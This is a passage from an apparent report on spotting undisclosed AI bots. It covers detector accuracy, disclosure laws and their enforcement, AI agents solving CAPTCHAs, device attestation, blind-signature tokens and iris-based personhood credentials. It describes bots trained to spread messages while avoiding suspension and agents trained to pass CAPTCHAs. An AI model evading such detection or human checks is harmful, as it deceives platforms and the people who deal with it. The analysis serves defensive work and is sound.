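Detectors use an account's history, such as its age, its followers and how often it posts. They also use signs of coordination, such as accounts that post at the same moments or push the same message. Text classifiers estimate whether AI wrote a message, so they can flag a person who used AI to polish a post.

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on which bots it is used on. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2019 to 2024. Some detectors were more than 98% accurate on particular benchmarks, but in other studies up to 29.6% of bots that used language models escaped detection.

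In a newer test on real platforms, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026) bought fake likes, comments, shares and views for their own posts in autumn 2025. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered this engagement and checked them again five weeks later. On average, the seven platforms had removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from about 13% in 2024. X had removed 82%, Facebook 39% and TikTok 4%. These accounts were for sale in bulk, and a bot that holds plausible conversations would probably last longer. Removal costs the sellers little, since a fake X account cost about 1.3 euro cents.

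Bots can also learn to avoid detection. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots. The software running the bots had learned, through trial and error in simulations, to spread a message while avoiding suspension. Ready-made detectors classified between 39% and 56% of accounts correctly. One scored 51% by labelling every account a bot, so about half the accounts it judged were bots and guessing would have worked about as well.

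Participants' combined reports did better, at 64.5%, when reports from more accurate participants counted for more. But nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots, and only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part. Retraining the detectors on accounts from the same experiment improved them considerably, but a platform can do this only after correctly identifying some of the bots in a campaign.

The best text classifiers rarely flag human writing as AI-generated, at least on longer texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the commercial classifier Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an openly available classifier wrongly flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram made more errors on AI-written text, detecting 70.8% of it in a set of non-English examples.

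Small tests can make classifiers look safer than they are. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 human-written texts, and neither made a mistake. With a sample that small, each could still mislabel up to 1.5% of human texts. The two also disagreed in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), where GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI-written. A short forum comment gives a classifier much less text to analyse than an article does.

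### Why rare bots lead to false accusations

Even a good detector will flag many people if bots are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, and its detector catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of people:

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots caught | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 237,500 | 15,000 | 6% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 29% |
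| 0.5% | 4,750 | 19,900 | 81% |

In the middle row, the platform has 50,000 bots and 950,000 people. The detector flags 47,500 of the bots and 19,000 of the people, so people make up 29% of the 66,500 flagged accounts. The detector is just as accurate in the last row, but there are 199 people for every bot, so it flags more people than bots.

Platforms often don't know how common bots are on their sites. Estimates of Twitter's bot share in 2022 ranged from 25% to 68%, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, while Meta estimated that about 3% of its accounts were fake in late 2024. On Change My View, the Zurich bots produced about 0.2% of the daily posts.

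If 0.5% of accounts were bots and the platform wanted people to make up no more than 5% of those flagged, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in 4,000. Pangram did better than that on the control web pages, but it was judging long texts, not accounts. The platform could also test flagged accounts a second time. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first, about 4,513 bots and 398 people would be flagged both times, and people's share of flagged accounts would fall from 81% to 8%. Real errors overlap, because someone who writes formulaic English may fail two text tests for the same reason. The second test should therefore use different evidence, such as a check for a human visitor or an appeal to a moderator.

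False positives matter less to researchers measuring a trend than to a platform banning an account, because the platform has to be right about that account. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied classifiers to nearly 500,000 posts and comments and compared communities in a way that cancelled out false positives. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in communities where people seek information than in hobby communities. Comments showed no such rise.

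### The enforcement record

SB 1001 seems to have led to no public enforcement action since it took effect in 2019. The law has no penalty of its own, so Stricke (2020) proposed in *People v. Robots* bringing civil cases under California's unfair-competition and fraud laws, and thought cases against commercial bots were the most likely to succeed. Any such case would first require someone to discover that they had been dealing with a bot.

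State attorneys general have become much more active against AI companies, but they rely on older consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their core allegation, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, is that the company deceptively marketed ChatGPT and related products as safe. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, also over safety claims.

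Character.AI's bankruptcy comes closer to the question of false identity, because the company's chatbots include characters that present themselves as therapists and doctors. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the case, but the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives the main concerns as users' private data and children's safety. These cases all involve well-known companies that openly offer AI products, and none is mainly about a bot secretly posing as an ordinary person.

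It is unclear whether any EU authority has acted against an undisclosed bot under Article 50(1), which has applied only since August 2026. These laws may have an effect even without cases, since some companies may have added a notice to avoid becoming the first case.

### Why silent operators are hard to reach

Under SB 1001, a prosecutor has to prove that the operator meant to mislead people. The best evidence would probably be the bot's instructions, such as "Never say you are AI", but the operator holds those, and the prosecutor may not know who the operator is. A court can order a platform to identify an anonymous account holder, but the First Amendment limits such orders, as Stricke discusses.

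The operator's motive can also decide whether the law applies. *This Week In Disinformation 19* (The Disinformation Observer, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of 304 AI-generated influencer accounts that supported President Trump. The evidence could not show whether commercial content farms, fraudsters or a political group ran them. A political group seeking votes might break SB 1001, but a content farm seeking only advertising revenue might not.

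Foreign operators are even harder to find and punish. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues made ten payments to sellers of fake engagement, who mostly used cryptocurrency, and could reliably trace only four. One seller based in Russia received an estimated $265,261 over two years. A Californian penalty of $2,500 per violation would do little to deter a business with no assets in the United States.

Openly available models remove another point of control. A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer who hides a bot and may have records that identify them, but someone who downloads a model can run it privately and remove any built-in disclosure. The EU's disclosure duty covers open-source providers too, but they can't stop people from altering downloaded copies.

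Platforms have the login records and network addresses that could connect a group of accounts, but SB 1001 doesn't require them to look for bots. Requiring platforms to remove undisclosed bots would put the duty on the companies best able to find them. It would also give those companies a reason to ban accounts on weak evidence, so such a law would need a right of appeal.

### Whether labels make silent bots look human

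A labelling law could help unlabelled bots if people came to assume that every unlabelled account was human. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are bots, and 80 of those bots are then labelled. Only 20 of the remaining 920 accounts are bots, so the chance that an unlabelled account is a bot falls from 10% to about 2%. People would be right to trust unlabelled accounts more, but they would also be less suspicious of the 20 unlabelled bots, which probably belong to the operators with the most to gain from deception.

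The California committee expected labels to have the opposite effect, by teaching people how common bots are and making them more vigilant. It gave no evidence for this, though people already suspect AI even in all-human groups. Change My View shows how a rule might reassure people too much. Logan MacGregor, one of its moderators, told Ho that it had been "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas", and the ban on undisclosed AI helped make it seem so.

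Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that these laws at least provide grounds to remove silent bots and sue their operators. The laws do little to help with removal, because platforms can already ban bots under their own rules, as Reddit did. They help more with lawsuits, since a state can demand records and seek penalties from a business it can identify. Such businesses have reason to hide their bots, because disclosure sharply reduced sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment. A law that makes them disclose is useful even if the operator of the false nurse stays out of reach. Platforms can reduce the false assurance by making clear that they haven't verified unlabelled accounts.

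## Checking for a human visitor with CAPTCHAs and their successors

Detectors judge accounts by their past activity, but a website can also check visitors when they sign up, log in or pay. For more than twenty years, websites have usually used a CAPTCHA for this. AI agents now pass many of these tests, so websites are turning to other evidence, such as browsing behaviour, a genuine phone or a cryptographic signature, though none of these directly shows that a person is there.

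### A test built on an unsolved problem

Nobody can prove that software will never pass a CAPTCHA because, as von Ahn and colleagues pointed out in 2003, the human brain is itself a program that passes. They borrowed a way around this from cryptography. Designers of a cipher assume that some mathematical problem is hard, such as finding the factors of a very large number, and then show that breaking the cipher would mean solving that problem. A CAPTCHA makes the same kind of assumption about a problem in AI. By their definition, it must meet three conditions:

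- At least a stated share of people can pass it with more than a stated probability.
- No current program solves the underlying AI problem at a stated accuracy and speed, and researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find.
- Anyone with a program that passes the test too often could use it to solve the underlying problem.

A CAPTCHA must work even if the attacker knows exactly how it works, apart from the random choices behind each puzzle. This rules out tests that depend on a secret stock of questions, since someone who obtained the stock could pass without any advance in AI.

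Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation, because either the test keeps bots out or somebody has solved a useful problem. But the second outcome leaves the website without a defence. A cipher's designer can respond to faster computers by using longer keys, but there is no equivalent way to make an AI problem harder. The nearest substitute is to repeat the test. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its success rate to 1%. The same rule cuts the success rate of a person who passes 90% of the time to 81%. A longer series with a lower pass mark avoids this, and in theory it can widen any gap between people and software, however small, including a gap in software's favour once software does better than people.

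The assumption that programs can't solve a CAPTCHA's problem doesn't have to hold for long. An encrypted letter may need to stay secret for decades, but a program written next year can't go back and take this year's tests. A CAPTCHA can therefore work until a program solves its problem, but another problem needs to be ready by then.

### When software overtook people

By 2023, published attacks were beating people on most common types. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 participants solve 14,000 puzzles from services that websites were using at the time. They compared the results with the best figures for software in earlier research:

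| Type | People: time | People: correct | Software: time | Software: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the software results came from different experiments in different years. The accuracy figures for distorted text also measure how often participants agreed with one another, and they rise to between 73% and 93% when capitalization is ignored. Software was still more accurate than people on all four CAPTCHA types that had figures for both.

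The puzzles also burdened honest visitors. People took 26.7% longer on average to solve a CAPTCHA while creating an account than when solving puzzles was the whole task. Older people were slower, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, or 4.5 seconds between the ages of 20 and 70. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of 574 people left before finishing, although they would have been paid. Some may have left because the task was dull. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, followed more than 3,600 real users for 13 months and confirmed that the setting affects solving time, which differed between password recovery and account creation.

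### AI agents on current puzzles

The attacks in the table mostly used software built for one kind of puzzle. AI agents are more general because they look at a web page and use its buttons much as a human visitor would. In May 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which covers 20 types, while every agent still solved far fewer. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026, leading models solved a simple animal-selection puzzle every time and a harder one, based on bingo, 80% to 90% of the time.

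Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested agents on ten types of puzzle and then made the conditions harder. In the strictest version, a right answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with properly working through the puzzle:

| Agent | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
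| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

The last two columns cover only some of the puzzle types, but on the same eight types, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% when the way it solved the puzzles counted. Watching how a visitor solves a puzzle therefore seems to stop agents better than the puzzle alone. The main results don't include people, so they don't show how many people would also fail the check.

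Training can make an agent much better at solving CAPTCHAs. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 50,000 puzzles of 20 types and used some of them to train a small open-weight model. Its success rate on new puzzles rose from 11.4% to 71.7%, higher than that of three much larger commercial models (49.4% to 69.2%). Two people who tried the same puzzles scored 94.1%. Before training, the small model often failed to submit an answer, so part of its original gap with people had little to do with human perception.

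People still do better on average in that test, but that isn't enough to protect a website. An agent that passes half the time gets in after two tries on average, so Liu and colleagues regard a 50% pass rate as a critical failure. Newer models than these are now available.

### Puzzles meant to restore the gap

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle around tasks that are difficult for AI agents, such as counting holes, judging shadows and recognising a shape that appears only when it moves. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles and took 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%.

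The selection process exaggerates this gap, because the researchers kept a puzzle type only if people passed more than 90% of a sample and Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30%. But five other models that played no part in the selection also did badly, so the puzzles were probably hard for agents in general at the time.

The gap may not last, because the 5.9% is best read as the score of a model that hadn't been trained on such puzzles. Agents often looked at the right part of the screen and then did the wrong thing, for example pressing "Submit" without dragging a jigsaw piece into place. Zhang and colleagues' training reduced a similar fault. Developers could also get endless training material, with answers, from the same kind of generators that supply websites with puzzles, since these produce 25 of the 27 types.

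*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests images in which a viewer has to see a whole that the parts don't reveal, such as a zebra made of scattered symbols. In its trial CAPTCHA, visitors had to pick every picture containing a named target from a grid of nine. Seven people got 66.07% of 16 puzzles right, while three models averaged 20.83%. General progress in AI doesn't necessarily close this gap. On the larger set of images behind the CAPTCHA, GPT-5.5 scored 15.6%, below the older GPT-5.1's 22.3%. But the best model beat people, 88% to 71%, on one type of image, animals drawn in sparse black-and-white outlines.

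A website could make up for so many human mistakes by repeating the test, as in von Ahn and colleagues' method. If it set ten of these puzzles and required five correct answers, about 92% of people and 4% of the models would pass, assuming every attempt were independent. At 20 seconds per puzzle, the check would take more than three minutes. In practice, more than 8% of people would probably fail, because someone who can't see the hidden shapes will keep getting the puzzles wrong.

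### What it costs to pay a person

Even a puzzle that no software could solve would not stop an attacker who pays people to solve it. Searles and colleagues describe CAPTCHA farms that sell this service. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, reports prices as low as $1 per thousand solutions.

Harder puzzles cost attackers more because people take longer to solve them, but the increase is too small to matter to most attackers. At a wage of $2 an hour, the 31 seconds a person needs to solve one of Liu and colleagues' puzzles cost about 1.7 cents, plus the farm's share. The cheapest agent cost about 46 cents per puzzle solved, and GPT-5.2 cost more than $100. If these puzzles defeated every agent, attackers would hire people instead, and a thousand solutions might cost $20 or $30.

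A CAPTCHA therefore works like a small tax on each visit. It can stop spam that earns a hundredth of a cent per message, but not fraud that earns $10 per account. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues priced fake X accounts at 1.3 euro cents each, which suggests that the tax can be very low, since that price had to cover whatever the seller spent to get past the sign-up checks. Passing a CAPTCHA shows only that someone or something able to solve the puzzle was available at that moment. The solver may not be the visitor, and may already have opened a thousand accounts.

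### Scoring behaviour

Many visitors never see a puzzle because a service has already judged them by their behaviour. Google's reCAPTCHA, which Searles and colleagues found on 68 of 200 popular websites, works roughly like this:

1. A script on the page collects details of the visitor's device and browser, and of how the visitor moves and clicks.
2. Google compares them with what it knows from elsewhere, such as cookies and activity on other websites, and calculates a risk score.
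3. The website decides whether to let the visitor in, show a puzzle or block the request.

In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product called Fraud Defense. Zhen (2026) says in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that it protects more than 14 million domains and is invisible to most users. According to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*, a website can show a challenge based on the risk score, the visitor's network address, the browser's description of itself or a bot's verified identity.

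People who block tracking tend to score badly because they withhold the evidence that would make them look ordinary. Someone who deletes cookies arrives without a history, like a newly started bot. Someone who uses Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, shares an address with strangers who may include attackers. Searles and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that Tor users get more and harder CAPTCHAs, but such scoring would likely have that effect. An AI agent working in its owner's everyday browser has an advantage because it comes with the owner's cookies and logins.

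A good score means that a visit resembles earlier visits the service considered genuine. It is a statistical guess about the visitor's browser and gives little information about how many other browsers the same person controls.

Collecting the evidence can also break the law. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined the scooter company Cityscoot €125,000 in March 2023 (*Geolocation of rental scooters*). Cityscoot used reCAPTCHA when customers created an account, logged in or recovered a password. The tool sent details of their devices to Google, and Cityscoot did not tell customers or get their consent, both of which Article 82 of the French Data Protection Act requires. In December 2023 CNIL found the same fault at the payment company NS Cards France, where it potentially affected 700,000 account holders. The total fine was €105,000 (*Electronic payment*).

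Both companies had also committed other breaches. Cityscoot had recorded the position of its rented scooters every 30 seconds, and NS Cards had stored almost 50,000 passwords unencrypted. The amounts therefore don't show how large a fine for the CAPTCHA alone would have been. The regulator did not ban reCAPTCHA, but faulted the companies for using it without information or consent. A site that asks for consent needs another way in for visitors who refuse, and bots can refuse too.

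### Checking the phone

A website can instead ask for device attestation, in which a phone or computer signs a statement that it is real hardware running approved software. The signing key is stored in a protected part of the device, where ordinary programs can't copy it.

Google's new challenge shows a QR code for the visitor to scan with a phone. Zhen describes it as "AI-resistant" and says Google designed it to make automated fraud uneconomic. It became available as a preview on 24 July 2026. According to Google's support page, an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, and an iPhone needs iOS 15 or later.

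That requirement is a problem for people who use a version of Android without Google's software, as heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* points out. CyberInsider names GrapheneOS, CalyxOS and /e/OS, which people install largely for privacy. For now, anyone who can't use the phone check can choose a visual or audio puzzle instead. This partly answers the objection but weakens the check, because a bot may be able to choose the puzzle too.

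Attestation forces attackers to use real devices, which they can't copy with software alone. But it doesn't show that a person is using the device, and one person may own many. Suppose a second-hand phone costs $50 and passes one check a minute for a month. It would complete about 43,000 checks at roughly a tenth of a cent each, the lowest price that Motoyama and colleagues found for human solvers. Limiting how often each phone can pass would raise that price, but some party would have to recognise the phone each time it returns. If that party also knows which websites the phone visits, it could use the checks to track people.

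### Separating the check from the visit

Privacy Pass is a way to check a device without letting the checker see where its owner goes. It began as a browser extension that gave people a batch of tokens for each CAPTCHA they solved, so that they could skip later ones. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the current version in 2024, and Apple has built a form of it into its devices since 2022. In Apple's system, a visit works as follows:

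1. The website asks the device for a token signed by an issuer it trusts. An issuer here signs tokens for devices and doesn't hand credentials to people.
2. The device picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to an attester, in this case Apple, which checks that the device is genuine.
3. The attester passes the disguised number to the issuer, which signs it without learning which device sent it.
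4. The device removes the disguise and gives the website the original number with a valid signature.
5. The website checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

The attester can identify the device but not the website, and the website receives only confirmation that a device passed. This privacy relies on a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. It is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a page the signer never sees.

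In a small example, the issuer publishes two numbers, 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret. After each calculation, everyone divides by 33 and keeps only the remainder.

1. The phone chooses 5 as its token and 2 as its mask. It cubes the mask, because the public number is 3, and gets 8. Then it multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves 7, and sends that 7 to be signed.
2. The issuer signs by raising what it received to its secret power. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves 28. It sends back 28.
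3. The phone divides 28 by its mask, 2, and gets 14. This is the signature on 5.
4. The website receives 5 and 14. It cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

This works because raising a number to the issuer's secret power undoes cubing. Signing therefore turned the cubed mask back into the plain mask, which the phone could divide out. (When a division doesn't come out evenly, a related calculation with remainders replaces it.) The result is 14, the same number the issuer would have produced by signing 5 directly.

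The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website only 5 and 14. Sharing these numbers wouldn't help them connect the two pairs, because many other tokens could have produced the same 7. A phone with the token 10 and the mask 16 would also have sent it. 16³ is 4,096, which leaves 4 when divided by 33, and 10 times 4 is 40, which leaves 7. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, because anyone could factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the secret.

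The mathematics hides only the link between the two pairs of numbers. If only one phone requested a token in the second before a visit, the timing could still reveal the link, as could a network address that both the attester and the website see. The token proves that some device passed the attester's check. An issuer may allow each device only a few tokens an hour, but an attacker with a thousand phones still gets a thousand allowances, as one would expect from Douceur's reasoning. Personhood credentials try to fix this by tying the allowance to a person, and some use zero-knowledge proofs to hide even more.

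### Bots that sign their requests

Some bots, such as search engine crawlers and shopping agents, do not need to pass as human, and their operators may want websites to recognise them. The usual ways of identifying a bot are poor. A bot can state its name in each request, but any other program can use the same name. Websites can keep lists of approved network addresses or share passwords with operators, but according to the IETF's *WG Action*, these methods have serious limitations in security, scale and management.

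The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, which started in October 2025, is developing a standard for bots to sign their requests. The bot's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching key secret. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check who sent it. An impostor who copies the bot's name still can't sign requests as that bot without the secret key.

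The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter covers search crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, crawlers that collect AI training data, and AI agents that use websites on someone's behalf. It excludes access to content that isn't intended for people, such as the interfaces through which programs or agents exchange data directly. It also excludes authenticating the end user, so a signed request from a shopping agent can show which company runs the agent, but not which customer sent it or whether that customer is a real person. Showing that would require a record of delegation.

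The group planned to submit its technical specifications by April 2026 and its operating guidance by August, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. An April working paper, IETF (2026), reported that members had disagreed about the scope. A few large companies could also end up deciding which bots count as respectable. An early *DRAFT Charter* warned against creating new "choke points" and barriers to new bots.

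Zhen says that Google's Fraud Defense is integrating Web Bot Auth, and its dashboard separates verified agents from suspected ones. A website can let in a signed agent where it would block an unknown program, which could give operators a reason to declare their bots. Most disclosure laws don't give them one. Only the website's software reads the signature, so a person who deals with the agent still needs a notice in words. Like a missing label, a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a bot.

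## Issuing one credential to each person

A website can't tell from a solved puzzle, a genuine phone or a signed request whether two visitors are different people. It can tell from personhood credentials, but only if the issuer enrolled each person only once. World, the best-known project to attempt this, considers it the hardest part of the job, according to *World ID implementing PoP at scale*, WorldDAO's copy of part of the project's white paper.

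Adler and colleagues list three ways for an issuer to check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential: official documents, biometrics and vouching by acquaintances. They mention simultaneous gatherings only as a way to start a vouching network, but credentials can also be issued at a gathering without such a network.

### Documents that a state has already checked

With a chip passport, enrolment can work like this:

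1. The applicant holds the passport against a phone, which reads the name, date of birth and face image on the chip.
2. The issuer checks the state's digital signature on that data.
3. The issuer compares the face image with the applicant, in person or through a camera.
4. If nobody has used the passport before, the issuer marks it as used and hands out a credential.

Adler and colleagues point out that the issuer can record that a passport has been used without recording which credential it led to. The issuer can then refuse a second application with the same passport without being able to trace the first credential.

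More than a billion chip passports are in circulation, so this method could reach more people than the others. World has also piloted it in Chile, Colombia, Malaysia and South Korea, letting people add a passport without an eye scan (Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option*). Many American identity cards have no signed chip, so an online check relies on a photo or video of the card, which AI can fake. A mobile driving licence avoids this because the state signs the record on the phone. The EU's digital identity wallet, which member states must offer by the end of 2026, could serve the same purpose.

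This method counts documents instead of people, so someone with French and Moroccan passports can enrol twice. Someone who renews a passport may also be able to, because the new one usually has a new number. The issuer could also compare names and dates of birth, but it would have to keep more personal data and would sometimes reject a new applicant who shares both with someone already enrolled. The method also depends on every state whose passports it accepts, since a corrupt official can issue a real passport to an invented person.

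### How the Orb turns an eye into a code

World, formerly Worldcoin, enrols people by photographing their irises with the Orb, a ball-shaped camera. By July 2026, it had verified more than 18 million people, who had used their credentials more than 475 million times, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). The project aims to reach a billion users, midian182 reports in *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users*.

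India's Aadhaar, a national identity programme, is far larger. The computer scientist John Daugman, who developed the iris codes that such systems use, says that India enrolled all 1.4 billion citizens and checked each new person against everyone already enrolled (Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*). But Aadhaar records who people are, so it isn't a personhood credential.

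A World ID doesn't always mean that an Orb has checked its holder. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* lists three kinds of proof. "Proof of Human" requires an Orb and is meant to show that someone is unique. "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick phone check, and "Proof of Attributes" uses government credentials to confirm details such as age. Each company chooses the level it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A website that wants one vote per person should therefore ask for Proof of Human.

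The Orb's check follows these steps:

1. The Orb photographs both eyes and tests whether a live person is in front of it.
2. Software finds the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, and unrolls it into a rectangle.
3. Filters measure the texture at many points. Each measurement falls into one of four categories, which the software writes as two bits.
4. The result is an iris code of 12,800 bits for each eye, with a mask marking the parts hidden by eyelids or lashes.
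5. The system compares the new codes with all the earlier ones. If none is close enough, it stores the new codes and the applicant gets a credential.

WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another chapter of the white paper, explains the third step. The four categories form a circle in which neighbours differ by only one bit, so a small measuring error changes the code very little. World has been replacing parts of this traditional method with neural networks. Tools for Humanity (2025), which makes the Orb, says the device keeps the data for a few seconds, sends an encrypted copy to the applicant's phone and then deletes its own copy.

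Two photographs of the same eye never give the same code, so the system measures the share of visible bits that differ. Suppose a newcomer's code is 10110010, a stored code is 11100011, and an eyelid hides the last two bits. Of the six visible bits, the second and fourth differ, so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits. Because people tilt their heads, the software repeats each comparison at 31 slightly different rotations (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024, *Large-Scale MPC*).

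### Searching codes that nobody holds whole

World once stored complete iris codes in encrypted form. In 2024 it moved to a system that splits each code among several parties, and said it had deleted the old codes (The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to set 'new standard' in data protection*). The method, secure multi-party computation, lets the parties compute a result together without showing one another their data.

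The Orb splits a number with simple arithmetic. To hide the number 1, for example, it could pick two random numbers below 100, say 37 and 85, and then choose a third, 79, to bring the total to 201, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. It sends one number to each of three parties. Each number looks random on its own, and so does any pair.

To compare codes in this form, Bloemen and colleagues write a 0 bit as 1, a 1 bit as −1 and a hidden bit as 0. They multiply the two codes position by position and add up the results. Each agreement adds 1, each disagreement subtracts 1, and hidden bits add 0. In the example above, four agreements and two disagreements give a total of 2. The parties can add their pieces separately, and to multiply them they have to exchange only a little scrambled data. At the end, the parties reveal whether any stored code matched, but not which one.

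With this arrangement, the parties exchange 2 megabytes of data to search a million codes, instead of about 3 gigabytes. Using eight powerful graphics chips for each party, the system made 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Checking one applicant takes 62 comparisons for each enrolled person (31 rotations for each of two eyes), so a search of 18 million people would take about a quarter of a second, and a billion about 14 seconds. Adding machines would shorten these times.

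The split protects people only if the parties don't combine what they hold. Recovering the secret in the example takes all three numbers, but any two parties in World's protocol could rebuild the codes. The protocol also assumes that every party follows the instructions, and one that didn't could make the result wrong. An earlier version had only two parties, according to an outside audit, Least Authority's *World* (2024). Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the operators as the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, South Korea's KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the project, runs any of the machines.

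The system has to keep some record of each person permanently, because people who could have their codes deleted could enrol again. This is hard to reconcile with privacy laws that give people a right to deletion.

### False matches among a billion people

The more people are enrolled, the more likely a newcomer is to match one of them by accident. Let f be the false-match rate, the probability that two different people match. The chance of not matching one enrolled person is 1 − f, so the chance of not matching any of N people is (1 − f)^N. The system therefore wrongly refuses a newcomer with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. If f is one in a billion, this probability is about 1% with ten million people enrolled, 1.8% with 18 million and 63% with a billion.

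The white paper gives three sets of error rates for a single eye, from Daugman's research, from tests of an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC, and from World's own cautious early estimate for outdoor use. In all three, the false-match rate f is above one in a billion. The rate for two eyes depends on how the system combines them. It can refuse an applicant if either eye matches, which roughly doubles f, or only if both eyes match the same person, which squares f if the eyes are independent.

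| Rates for one eye: false matches; missed matches | Wrongly refused at 18 million, if either eye is enough | Wrongly refused at 1 billion, if both must match | Repeat applicants missed, if both must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate: 1 in 1 million; 0.5% | nearly 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Daugman: 1 in 9 million; 0.014% | 98% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| NEC: 1 in 100 million; 4.5% | 30% | 0.00001% | 8.8% |

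World's performance outside the laboratory was close to Daugman's figures, according to WorldDAO. These are the project's own numbers, but if they are right, a system that requires both eyes to match would wrongly refuse few people, about two by the time it reached 18 million people and about 6,000 by the time it reached a billion.

It is less clear which rule World has used. The white paper says the both-eyes rule is necessary for billions of users, but Bloemen and colleagues describe the second eye as extra protection against missed duplicates, which sounds like the either-eye rule. At the published rates, the either-eye rule would by now turn away almost every newcomer, so World must either require both eyes to match or use a much stricter threshold than the one behind those rates.

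The both-eyes rule makes cheating easier, because someone who wants a second credential has to spoil the match in only one eye, perhaps with a patterned contact lens, if the Orb doesn't detect it. The missed-match rates above don't include deliberate disguise.

Setting a stricter threshold also reduces false matches. Daugman compares the bits of two different eyes to about 245 tosses of a coin. (His codes have 2,048 bits, but neighbouring bits tend to agree.) Around half the tosses come up heads, and the chance of fewer than 30% heads is below one in a billion. Small changes in the threshold therefore make an enormous difference:

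| Largest share of bits that may disagree | Predicted false-match rate | Rate measured by NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 30% | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| 28% | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 40 billion |

The measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose largest test made 1.2 trillion comparisons. The 63% figure therefore reflects the risk of keeping the same threshold as the database grows, not a limit on iris recognition. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* makes the same argument about national databases. Daugman estimates that a threshold of 29% for both eyes gives a false-match rate of about 1 in 10²⁰, so even one false match among 12 billion people would be unlikely.

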